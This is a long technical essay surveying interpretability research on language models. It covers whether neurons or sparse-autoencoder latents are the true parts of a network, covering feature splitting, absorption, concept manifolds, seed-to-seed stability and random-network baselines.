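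Cammarata counts each half of a neuron's axis as a separate unit. This is reasonable, but the architecture singles out only the axis, so splitting it is already a decision about parts. The estimate also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls such growth "recursive generalization" and counts the result as a sensible extension of a single job, though a stricter judge would count two. Cammarata concedes that the percentage depends on such choices and on how many weak activations are included, and says that the reason things share a neuron matters much more than the exact figure.

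The essay's other evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image model with a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape common to both. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. After Cammarata made ordinary improvements to the architecture, without changing the model's size or training data, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as cars in general, and larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. If superposition were at work, the smaller versions should have combined unrelated things in the same neuron. But the experiment also shows that a privileged basis is not enough to make neurons interpretable, since the original model had one too.

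The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) includes other researchers' doubts. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of the leading models' inner workings are understood. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because it is possible to know what each neuron responds to without knowing how hundreds of thousands of them together produce an answer. Cammarata agrees that the importance of combinations is an open question.

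In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report firmer numbers for a mixture-of-experts model, whose MLPs consist of many small "experts", with a router selecting which of them process each token. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single causal role or one that far outweighed the others. Given a short written description of a neuron, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether it would fire on a passage, but the test was easy because the comparison passages were random text. The stronger evidence is that simulated activations undid 73% of the restorable damage from ablating a neuron.

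inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models in the Gemma 3 family needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, 21.5% against 37.9% for the smallest, but the number they needed went up from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody reads an explanation with 286,000 parts, however clear each one is. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens by kind. inneratom-ai has not yet run that check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters raises a different worry, about which prompts such tests use, and recalls that the field set out to anticipate behaviour in situations outside the training data. Activations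 that hardly matter on ordinary text might matter there.

Judging neurons by what they add to the output, as Shone and Dunlap did, can change whether they seem polysemantic. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. It pushes the model towards "John" in both cases, though judged by its inputs it is a textbook polysemantic neuron. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name.

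Shone and Dunlap read a neuron's output with the J-lens, a linear map from a model's intermediate activations to concepts. Using the J-lens takes some judgement, as interpreting neurons does. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that noisy token positions corrupt the average used to build it, and they developed a cleaner version. Even with a perfect lens, the "John" neuron would have one job if judged by its outputs and two if judged by its inputs. The same choice between earlier and later connections gave two ways to divide (3, 1), and here it determines whether the neuron counts as polysemantic.

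### Directions in the stream

The residual stream has no neurons, so neurons can't be its parts. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that networks compress features into overlapping directions in the stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors thinks that compression everywhere would create too much interference, and that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. The dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B make this plausible. Its neurons, about 460,000 in total, all write to a stream of 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors have to overlap.

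Dividing the stream into what each neuron wrote gives a definite account of how its vector was produced, but later layers receive only the sum. If one neuron writes (1, 0) and another writes (0, 1), the stream holds (1, 1), the same vector it would hold if a third neuron alone had written (1, 1). No later layer can respond differently to the two cases.

The alternative is to treat directions as the parts. Many researchers work with the linear representation hypothesis, that the high-level concepts a network uses correspond to directions in its activations. If so, adding a direction at greater strength should produce more of the same concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one steering vector (a vector added to activations to change behaviour) to steer for a different task at each of four strengths. Two other vectors each steered for one task,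 but their sum steered for an unrelated task. Because Hewitt produced these vectors by training, they show that a direction can fail to correspond to a single concept, but not that this is true of the directions a network normally uses.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. The vector is fixed, but given Hewitt's result, we can't assume that its meaning is fixed too. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers.

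### From special axes to real parts

A network's architecture does not always determine how to divide it into parts. In one two-neuron network, the neurons take a number $x$ and compute ReLU($x$) and ReLU($-x$). Each later weight acts on either their sum, which is the absolute value of $x$, or their difference, which is $x$ itself. For $x = -3$, the neurons output 0 and 3, so the sum is 3 and the difference is −3. Both neurons lie on privileged axes and are easy to describe, since one measures how far $x$ is above zero and the other how far below, but nothing later in the network uses either of them alone. A researcher could correctly list the parts as either the two neurons or the absolute value and the signed value.

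Interpretability is even weaker evidence that a candidate is a real part of the network. The "blue square" latent was easy to interpret, but it was still a combination of "blue" and "square". A network's real parts, if it has any, also may not match concepts that people have words for.

Defenders of neurons can reply that their case never relied on readability alone. Tigges and colleagues name three results that would have counted against neurons: individual neurons might have had no identifiable causal role, fired strongly on inputs that no short description covers, or been impossible to describe precisely enough to predict when they fire. Neurons mostly passed these tests. Researchers also don't have to train anything to get neurons, whereas the latents of an SAE can change between training runs. Arora and colleagues conclude from this that until someone knows what the true features are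 like, it is prudent to get as much as possible from neurons first.

That is a good argument for starting with neurons, but their defenders also group and divide them. The explanation of the Dallas question uses groups of neurons, which Arora and colleagues steered. Tigges and colleagues instead divide a neuron's activity into "modes", one for each causal role. One of their neurons is for Colorado and has a rare second mode for "tornado". If the part with a single job is the mode, this neuron contains two parts, but if it is the group, each neuron in the Texas group is only a piece of a part. Arora and colleagues say that the field still needs principled ways to group neurons, since even a reasonably complete circuit has too many for a person to follow. Any such method needs a rule for which neurons belong together, which the privileged basis doesn't provide.

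## Whether features are atomic

Neurons have to be grouped to give explanations that a person can follow, but the network doesn't supply a rule for grouping them. SAEs were supposed to avoid this problem by learning parts that are already the right size. If they did, then beyond some dictionary size, larger SAEs would learn the same features, with none missing and none that can be split further, but nobody has found such a size.

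### From one latent to many

Bricken and colleagues called this division of the base64 latent "feature splitting". They found three base64 latents in a dictionary of 4,096 latents and many more in a dictionary of 16,384. The pieces are not arbitrary, as the one that responds mostly to digits shows. It gives digits a much lower score as the next token than the other two do, a detail that the broad latent hides. The lower score is correct because the tokenizer would have merged two adjacent digits into one token.

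Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of "true features", many of them packed into tight clusters of similar directions. A small dictionary would summarise them with roughly one latent per cluster, and a larger one would separate the features within each cluster. If so, dictionary size matters less than it seems to, because dictionaries of every size describe the same features at different levels of detail.

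Bricken and colleagues traced their latents for mathematics and physics text through three dictionaries of different sizes, and found that latents at one size both split and merged to form latents at the next. If the dictionaries gave coarser and finer views of one set of features, then in the simplest case the latents would form a tree, with each broad latent splitting into narrower ones. That view would explain the splitting more easily than the merging.

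### Why sparsity favours compounds

The coloured shapes from earlier show how merging can happen. The usual sparsity penalty is lower for the nine combinations than for the six separate colours and shapes, because each input needs one active latent instead of two. Many newer SAEs instead limit the number of active latents, which makes the difference larger. If the limit is one, the separate list can represent a blue square's colour or its shape but not both, so it loses half of the activation's squared length, while the combined list loses none.

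The combinations do better only if the dictionary has room for all nine. A dictionary with six latents does best with the six separate ones, since any six combinations would leave three kinds of input badly reconstructed. So in this example the smaller dictionary finds the atoms and the larger one doesn't, the reverse of what Bricken and colleagues' conjecture would suggest. This happens even though colour and shape are independent, so "blue square" adds no information about the data beyond "blue" and "square".

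### What a larger dictionary adds

Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to find out how much of a larger dictionary is new information and how much is information a smaller dictionary already represents but divides differently. They copy a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measure the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the smaller SAE was missing something, and they call the latent novel. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the stitched version counts it twice. They call this a reconstruction latent, and it can replace similar latents in the smaller SAE.

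They applied this to eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and to two trained on Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Testing every combination of latents would have taken too much computation, so they classified latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In GPT-2, they counted a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. For Gemma, a cutoff of 0.4 worked.

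The SAE with 1,536 latents has a latent for the phrase "make sure", and no latent in the SAE with 768 has a cosine similarity to it above about 0.3. The smaller SAE's reconstruction error was 3.29 where that latent was active and 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE's error also rose where the latent was active, but only half as much. Adding all of the larger SAE's latents that had no close match in the smaller SAE cut the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%.

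This is good evidence that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete. It can't show that every dictionary is incomplete, but the last doubling, to 98,304 latents, still reduced the error from 1.21 to 1.14.

The reconstruction latents bear on atomicity. Some resembled a single latent in the smaller dictionary, as one would expect from splitting. Others resembled several at once, as a compound would. (A "blue square" direction has a similarity of 0.71 to both "blue" and "square", just over the cutoff.)

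### Taking Einstein apart

To test for compounds directly, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions in the first one's dictionary. This meta-SAE approximates each of the 49,152 directions by combining about four entries from a much shorter list of 2,304 "meta-latents". Besides "scientist" and "Germany", the meta-latents for the Einstein latent included famous people, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The meta-SAE split the latent for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

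These labels are informative, since the language model GPT-4o-mini could use descriptions of a latent's pieces to pick the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, and replacing them with those latents did little harm. Many latents in a large dictionary are therefore roughly sums of latents from a small one, and so not atomic.

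The meta-SAE explained only about 55% of the variation among the directions, so much of what distinguishes the Einstein latent may lie outside its listed pieces. Bricken and colleagues point out that latents with similar effects on the output should have similar directions, which could also explain the overlap. A network could represent Einstein as a single unit and still promote many of the same next words as it does for other scientists. A meta-SAE is itself an SAE, with a size and a sparsity level that someone chose, so it would return pieces of some kind for almost any dictionary. It can show that a latent is divisible by this method, but not that the pieces are atoms. Leask and colleagues don't claim that they are, and advise people to try several dictionary sizes and use whichever suits the task.

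### Latents with holes in them

A broad latent can also survive in a larger dictionary but stop responding to some of its cases. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, they found a latent that seems to mean "starts with S". It fires on most words that start with S but not on "short", which has a separate latent. Ablating the "short" latent badly damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but had no significant effect if they first removed the "starts with S" direction from that latent. The "short" latent was therefore supplying the first-letter information that the broad latent supplies for other words.

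As with the blue square, the word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE incurs a smaller sparsity penalty by using one latent that points along both directions instead of two separate latents. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four synthetic features whose directions were at right angles. When the features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only in the presence of another, the SAE learned a latent for their sum and switched off the broader latent whenever the narrower feature was present. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, and changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

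This matters for anyone using latents as detectors, since a latent for deception could similarly miss some cases of deception. Ordinary splitting can be harmless by comparison. Another SAE had separate latents for words starting with uppercase and lowercase L, and Chanin and colleagues say either the pair or a single latent could be more useful depending on the context.

### Concepts that form a shape

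So far each concept has had one direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked at concepts that vary continuously. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences about days, years, temperatures and colours, and found that the activations for each concept lay along a simple shape: a circle for days of the week, a helix for years, a line for temperatures and a curved surface for colours. They call these shapes manifolds, a term they admit is "partly convention" and "partly hope". The model seems to use these shapes, since its answers changed smoothly when they moved an activation in small steps from the average for one day towards the average for the next.

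A circle has no preferred directions, so many dictionaries describe it equally well. Take a circle of radius 1, with every point equally common, and a dictionary of six directions spaced 60 degrees apart, starting at 0. A second dictionary has the same six directions turned by 30 degrees. Either can rebuild any point exactly from the two nearest directions:

| Point on the circle | First dictionary (0°, 60°, …) | Second dictionary (30°, 90°, …) |
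|---|---|---|
| 20° | 0.74 + 0.39 = 1.14 | 0.20 + 0.88 = 1.09 |
| 50° | 0.20 + 0.88 = 1.09 | 0.74 + 0.39 = 1.14 |

Total activation determines the sparsity penalty. Each dictionary has a slightly lower penalty for some points, but their penalties over the whole circle are equal. The same is true of dictionaries rotated by any other angle. More data of the same kind would never favor one dictionary over another, although other facts might. For example, if later weights read the circle along seven directions, one per day of the week, that would be a reason to prefer the dictionary with those directions.

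Bhalla and colleagues describe two ways an SAE can represent such a shape. It can use a small, fixed group of latents as coordinates for every point, or it can tile the shape, with each latent responding to one stretch of it. They trained SAEs of five designs on Llama and found a mixture of the two that they call dilution, in which many overlapping latents share a shape and no compact group accounts for it. When representing calendar years, for example, most SAEs learned some latents that responded to the last digit, and so fired on every tenth year, and others that carried information about the decade.

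When they compared different SAEs, the individual latents matched poorly, but the match was strong when they compared only how the SAEs' latents behaved on a particular shape. They conclude that the SAEs preserve the shapes, and that different sets of latents can be equally valid ways of covering them. For these concepts, then, there may be no true set of latents, just as there is no true set of coordinates for the residual stream.

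Their results also complicate stitching. Latents that tile different parts of one shape can point in quite different directions, and Bhalla and colleagues could not reliably group them by cosine similarity. They did better when they grouped latents by which ones fired together or excluded one another. Some of the latents that Leask and colleagues counted as novel could therefore be new pieces of shapes that the smaller dictionary already partly covered.

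One response is to treat the whole shape as the atom. This is reasonable for a circle, because its two coordinates are not independent features. Once you know one, only two values of the other are possible. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) presents an autoencoder whose latents can each represent a whole shape. Each latent adds up squared readings of the activation. On a circle of radius 1 around the origin, the sum $x^2 + y^2$ equals 1 at every point, and it stays the same if the axes are rotated. One latent can therefore cover the whole circle, which removes the need to choose between tilings.

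Dooms and colleagues trained versions that differed only in how strongly they favoured sparsity, and the decompositions were still not unique. Individual latents agreed by only 15–50%, while the overall space they covered agreed by more than 90% when the sparsity levels were similar. Dooms and colleagues suggest worrying less about which decomposition is true and more about which is interpretable. That may be premature, since they have not yet ablated these latents to see whether the model relies on some more than others.

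### Blaming the objective

Someone who believes in atomic features can reply that these results show a flaw in SAEs, not that atomic features don't exist. A method that rewards compounds will find them whatever the network contains. The absorption experiment with invented features supports this reply, because the atoms were there by construction and the SAE still missed one. Splitting is therefore weak evidence that networks lack atoms. Peng and colleagues go further and predict that broad features that split will return in larger dictionaries. Researchers who divide a network's weights instead of its activations have also reported less splitting.

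If the training objective causes the problem, a better objective should help. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) trained an SAE and a meta-SAE together, and penalised the SAE whenever the meta-SAE could easily rebuild the SAE's directions. The gains on GPT-2 large were modest. Latents fired together 7.5% less often and an automated interpretability score rose by 7.6%, while reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. A much stronger penalty made latents fire together more often, which Levinson attributes to forcing apart directions that do have something in common. *C2R* (2026) adds a term to the training objective that encourages consistency across samples, and reports less absorption and less similarity between latents than two standard designs.

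These methods build in different standards of atomicity. For the coloured shapes, making the latents more atomic meant replacing "blue square" with two broader latents. In Levinson's main example, it meant replacing one latent for the word "too" with two narrower ones, for "too hot" and "me too". Levinson also allows that Einstein may deserve a dictionary entry even though it can be divided.

*C2R* measures the average similarity between each latent and its closest neighbour. This works for the coloured shapes, where the score is 0.5 for the nine combinations and 0 for the six separate directions. But the score is 0 for both the straight and the diagonal division of (3, 1), so it doesn't distinguish them. A lower score usefully shows that latents overlap less, but two dictionaries with different parts can both reach the lowest score.

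*Tree SAE* (2026) proposes learning broad and narrow features together in a hierarchy instead of a flat list. It argues that compounds prevent an SAE from learning a unique set of atoms, because they can reconstruct as well with fewer active latents. A hierarchy suits cases like punctuation, where, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out, a dictionary may end up with latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for the general category, which may be what the model uses. A hierarchy can include both the general latent and the specific ones, but the number of punctuation features then depends on the level at which they are counted.

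### Atomic for a given purpose

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, proposed judging a dictionary by whether it supplies "atomic interpretable units". By atomic they mean that an explanation assigns credit to the unit directly, without dividing it further. They set five criteria:

- no two latents duplicate each other
- the latents cover every concept
- each latent stands for one concept
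- no latent goes unused
- only a few latents are active on any input

The first four amount to a one-to-one match between latents and concepts. The fifth is for the reader, who can't use an explanation with a thousand terms.

Zhang and Wang tested more than 600 SAEs, focusing on "dominant" latents, those that account for the largest share of total activation. They gave a language model a description of each latent and had it rank three passages by how strongly they activated the latent. It got the order exactly right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest, compared with about 17% for guessing. The gap is small, and two of the seven SAE designs showed no significant gap. Duplication was a clearer problem, as the most dominant quarter had a median of 1.64 times as many near-duplicates per latent as the dictionary average.

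Some near-duplicates have similar effects but fire in different contexts, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In an SAE for the small model Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They rarely fire together, but their directions have a similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations had much the same effect on its output. They are two features if we identify features by when they fire, but close to one if we go by their effects, which is roughly the reverse of the "John" neuron.

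The framework is useful for finding such faults, but it does not determine how many units a network has. The criteria compare a dictionary with a set of concepts, and someone has to choose the set and its level of detail. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that one could infer the right concepts for a real model only by assuming that the dictionary is already about the right size and that its features are at a level people can check.

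In the coloured-shapes example, the six-latent dictionary meets all five criteria if the concepts are three colours and three shapes, while the nine-latent dictionary meets them, with fewer active latents, if the concepts are nine kinds of object. A defender of atomic features would want to choose between these lists of concepts by looking at what the network's later layers respond to. That would work if every later neuron responded either to one colour regardless of shape or to one shape regardless of colour. But if some neurons also responded only to blue squares, there would be a reason to keep both lists of concepts.

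## Whether the same features return in repeated training

An SAE starts training from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed that has nothing to do with the network under study. If a latent is a real part of that network, SAEs of the same design trained on the same activations should find it whatever the seed. If it appears with one seed but not another, the method must be at least partly responsible, because the network was the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran this test on three language models and found that the seed makes a large difference.

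### Matching the latents of two runs

Two runs store their latents in different orders, so researchers first have to decide which latent in one dictionary corresponds to which in the other. They usually compare directions by cosine similarity. One way is to pair each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, but two latents can then end up with the same partner. Suppose one run has latents A and B, another has C and D, and their similarities are:

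| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.50 |

C is the nearest neighbour of both A and B. The Hungarian algorithm prevents such double matches by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs A with C and B with D, for a total of 1.45, compared with 1.10 for the alternative pairing. If a match requires a similarity of at least 0.7, B has a match under the nearest-neighbour rule but not under the one-to-one rule. Paulo and Belrose tried both rules on real dictionaries and found that the choice made little difference.

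The threshold matters more. A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. That is far too close to be a coincidence, since two random directions in 768 dimensions have an average similarity of about 0.03, ignoring sign. But two latents that similar can still represent different things, since a latent for "blue square" would count as a match for a latent for "blue".

A looser threshold would let in much worse matches. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on different amounts of data. They matched each SAE's latents to those of an SAE trained on 500 million tokens, running the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. For an SAE trained on 5 million tokens, the two runs chose the same partner for 66.6% of latents, but only 2.2% of latents both met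 this condition and had similarities above 0.7. One pair with a similarity of around 0.5 matched a latent for medical topics with a latent for mathematical expressions and code.

With 50 million training tokens, the stricter figure rose to 28.9%, although reconstruction was already close to that of the SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Two SAEs can therefore reconstruct the activations about equally well using different latents.

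### Why two runs might disagree

Paulo and Belrose used the strict rule, which counts a latent as shared only if it has the same partner in both pairings and both similarities are at least 0.7. They trained the SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. For one MLP of Pythia-160M, two SAEs with 32,768 latents shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30%. They then compared nine runs on the Pythia model, and about 35% of a run's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. That share fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

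Many of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given its description could predict with 86.5% accuracy when the latent fired. The latent assigned as its match in another run had a similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to single characters inside longer words.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to decompose the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. The second point is hard to dispute, since each run misses readable latents that another run finds. But disagreement between runs doesn't show that no complete list exists. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on more and more data will converge if four conditions hold: the runs have the same objective, the data represent the activations well enough, training gets close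 to the best possible dictionary, and the best dictionary is unique apart from the order of its latents. Any of these could fail. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the third failing, because an SAE's loss has many local optima (solutions that no small change improves) and training can settle in any of them. If they are right, there may still be a single best dictionary that training fails to reach.

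### Ninety-six runs on one layer

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each latent reappears when training is repeated. They trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with at most 64 active at a time. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent whose decoder direction had a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. A latent with a counterpart in 76 of the 95 has a reappearance rate of 0.8.

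The average rate was about 0.75, but few latents had rates close to that. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and about 10% were unstable. They describe relatively few latents as being in the middle, though 38% fall in neither group. The proportions vary widely between networks and dictionaries. The unstable share was 0.5% in one layer of Gemma 2 2B and 47% in a large dictionary for a layer of Pythia-160M.

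These figures look better for SAEs than the 42% overlap in Pythia, partly because the test is easier. It ignores the encoder, and the dictionaries are half the size. (A larger dictionary usually means less overlap between seeds.)

Unstable latents have little effect on the model. Because they were active on fewer tokens than stable ones (0.18% on average, against 0.44%), Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still barely changed the reconstruction and only modestly affected GPT-2's next-token predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more damage to both. The word "substring" appears in 39% of automatic descriptions of unstable latents, such as one that responds to words starting with "Tor", but in only 11% of descriptions of stable latents, which more often respond to whole phrases such as "so as to".

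As the SAEs' training data grew from 10 million tokens to 10 billion, the share of unstable features fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

### How a space can recur when its axes do not

An unstable latent may be a different description of something that every run finds. Suppose one run learns three directions:

$$(1,0,0),\quad (0,1,0),\quad (0,0,1)$$

and another run learns

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,-1),\quad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,2,2),\quad \tfrac{1}{3}(2,-1,2)$$

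Suppose two training runs each learn three latents whose directions are unit vectors at right angles to one another. Each direction from one run has a cosine similarity of either 0.67 or −0.33 with each direction from the other, so at a threshold of 0.7 none of the latents reappears. But both sets of directions span the same three-dimensional space. If that space is a small subspace of a network's activations, both runs recovered it and differ only in the axes they use within it.

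The data may still favour one set of axes, as with the straight and diagonal parts of (3, 1). If many activations were like (3, 0, 0), they would favour the first set, because the second would need all three latents to represent them, and one of those latents would need a negative activation, which an SAE doesn't allow.

Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic case in which SAEs recover a region but not the features in it. They created 100 features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time. The latents for the other 20 had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25, although the runs partly agreed on the plane.

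Here the unstable latents are a case of underdetermination, because the 20 features are real by construction. The activations contained enough information to find some of them. The researchers selected examples in which only one unstable latent was active, subtracted the contribution of all the other latents, and grouped what was left. The groups were closer to the true features than the original latents were. This worked partly because the researchers already knew how many features to look for, which nobody knows for a language model. For the circle of weekdays, by contrast, no amount of such data would determine the axes. Both cases can produce a low reappearance rate, so the rate alone doesn't distinguish them.

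The evidence that GPT-2's unstable latents behave like this is good but not conclusive. By a measure called effective rank, they occupy 59–65% of the stream's 768 dimensions, compared with about 81% for the stable ones. That is still at least 450 dimensions, and a random direction would have more than half of its squared length inside a space of that size, so we should expect some overlap between runs. In a more informative test, a simple classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their directions in one run did almost as well on the latents of another run, so instability is concentrated in much the same regions each time. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent arises from a choice of axes.

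### Making runs agree

Some SAE designs are much more consistent than others, so the share of stable latents depends on the method as well as the network. In the same layer of GPT-2, an older type of SAE, with a ReLU and a penalty on total activity, had 81% stable latents and 0.3% unstable ones. It captured 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for the SAEs limited to 64 active latents.

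Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. But during this training some latents drifted towards directions that reappear less often, which suggests that those directions are useful for reconstruction.

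A third approach is to change the training objective. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added an L2 penalty on the SAE's weights, which is proportional to the sum of their squares. They trained SAEs on a layer of Pythia-70M with three seeds. The share of latents that met the strict matching rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. This share counts only live latents, those whose encoder and decoder directions still resemble each other, and the penalty left far fewer of them. In one setting, only 1,699 of 16,384 latents were still live. The number of shared latents therefore grew much less than their share did, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mostly selects a better dictionary size, but they have not yet compared it with an ordinary SAE that has about 1,500 latents.

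Agreement of this kind need not be evidence about the model, because it is easy to produce artificially by reusing a random seed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, the company's public collection. Other researchers had matched latents between neighbouring layers in that collection, and the shared seed may explain much of their success. The comparison of data sizes may have a similar problem. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latents have the same position in both dictionaries. With thousands of latents, this would be very unlikely unless the runs had the same starting weights.

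A penalty can also make runs agree by favouring some directions arbitrarily. For the circle, a rule that one direction must lie along the first coordinate would make all runs agree, but that agreement would not be evidence about the circle. Some common penalties would have this effect in the residual stream, where the coordinates are arbitrary. An L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, is 1 for the direction (1, 0) and 1.41 for the same direction after a 45-degree rotation, so it favours directions that lie along the coordinates. An L2 penalty is 1 for both, so this bias can't explain the agreement that Jedryszek and Crook produced in Pythia.

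The agreement between runs could still come from a general preference for few latents with small weights. That preference may be right, as may a preference for sparse descriptions, but agreement that appears after researchers impose it isn't evidence that it is. Better evidence would be an improvement on a test that the penalty doesn't directly reward. Jedryszek and Crook tested whether adding latents' directions to the model's activations changed its text as the latents' descriptions predicted. The success rate was 6.3% for the ordinary SAE and 13.0% for the penalised one. However, they could test only latents with valid descriptions, which were all 300 sampled from the ordinary SAE but 185 of the 300 from the penalised one. Counting the missing 115 as failures would lower the 13.0% to 8.0%, so the result supports the penalty only weakly.

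### Readable latents from random networks

Researchers often treat a clear description as evidence that a latent is real. One way to check this is to apply the same procedure to a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did so with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on four versions of each model:

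- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same average size and spread
- the same random model, but with the trained vectors for each token kept in place

They also included a control in which the trained model received new random noise for every token, which should make the SAE's latents impossible to describe. For each SAE, a language model described 100 latents and then used each description to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the latent. The scores for the random models were close to those for the trained ones and far above those for the noise control.

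Even a random network gives the word "small" much the same vector each time it appears, so an SAE can learn a latent for "small" and a language model can describe it. Latents in the random models mostly responded to one token or a few. In later layers of the trained models, latents responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these had accurate descriptions too. Heap and colleagues therefore say only that a high average score can't show that an SAE has found something the network learned, not that SAEs learn nothing from training.

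Recurrence distinguishes a trained network from a random one better than description quality does. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and again found many latents with good descriptions. But the share of stable latents was much lower than in the trained GPT-2 across a wide range of matching thresholds. The stable latents in the trained model therefore depend on what training did to the network, not only on the text and the transformer architecture.

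### Dictionaries that hardly learn

The other kind of control leaves the network unchanged and restricts what the SAE can learn. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with ones whose decoder directions were random and fixed, so training could change only the encoder and the offsets. In a less restricted version, each direction could move but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. In a space with as many dimensions as theirs, the chance that any of 73,728 such latents could reach a given direction is below one in 10³⁰⁰.

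The scores below are for a layer of Gemma 2 2B. Concept prediction measures how accurately a single latent can identify a property of a text, such as its language or sentiment, where 0.5 is chance. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as which language people speak there.

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Directions near random start | Directions fixed at random |
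|---|---|---|---|
| Variation captured | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Concept prediction | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

Descriptions of latents were almost as accurate for the SAE held near its random start as for the ordinary one, at 0.88 against 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they say that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. Across three layers of two models, ordinary SAEs captured significantly more variation in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on concept prediction and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The tests may also be poor at telling good SAEs from bad ones. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the benchmark suite they came from and found its scores noisier and less discriminating than researchers had assumed. Still, if a nearly random dictionary can score this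 well, a good score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's parts.

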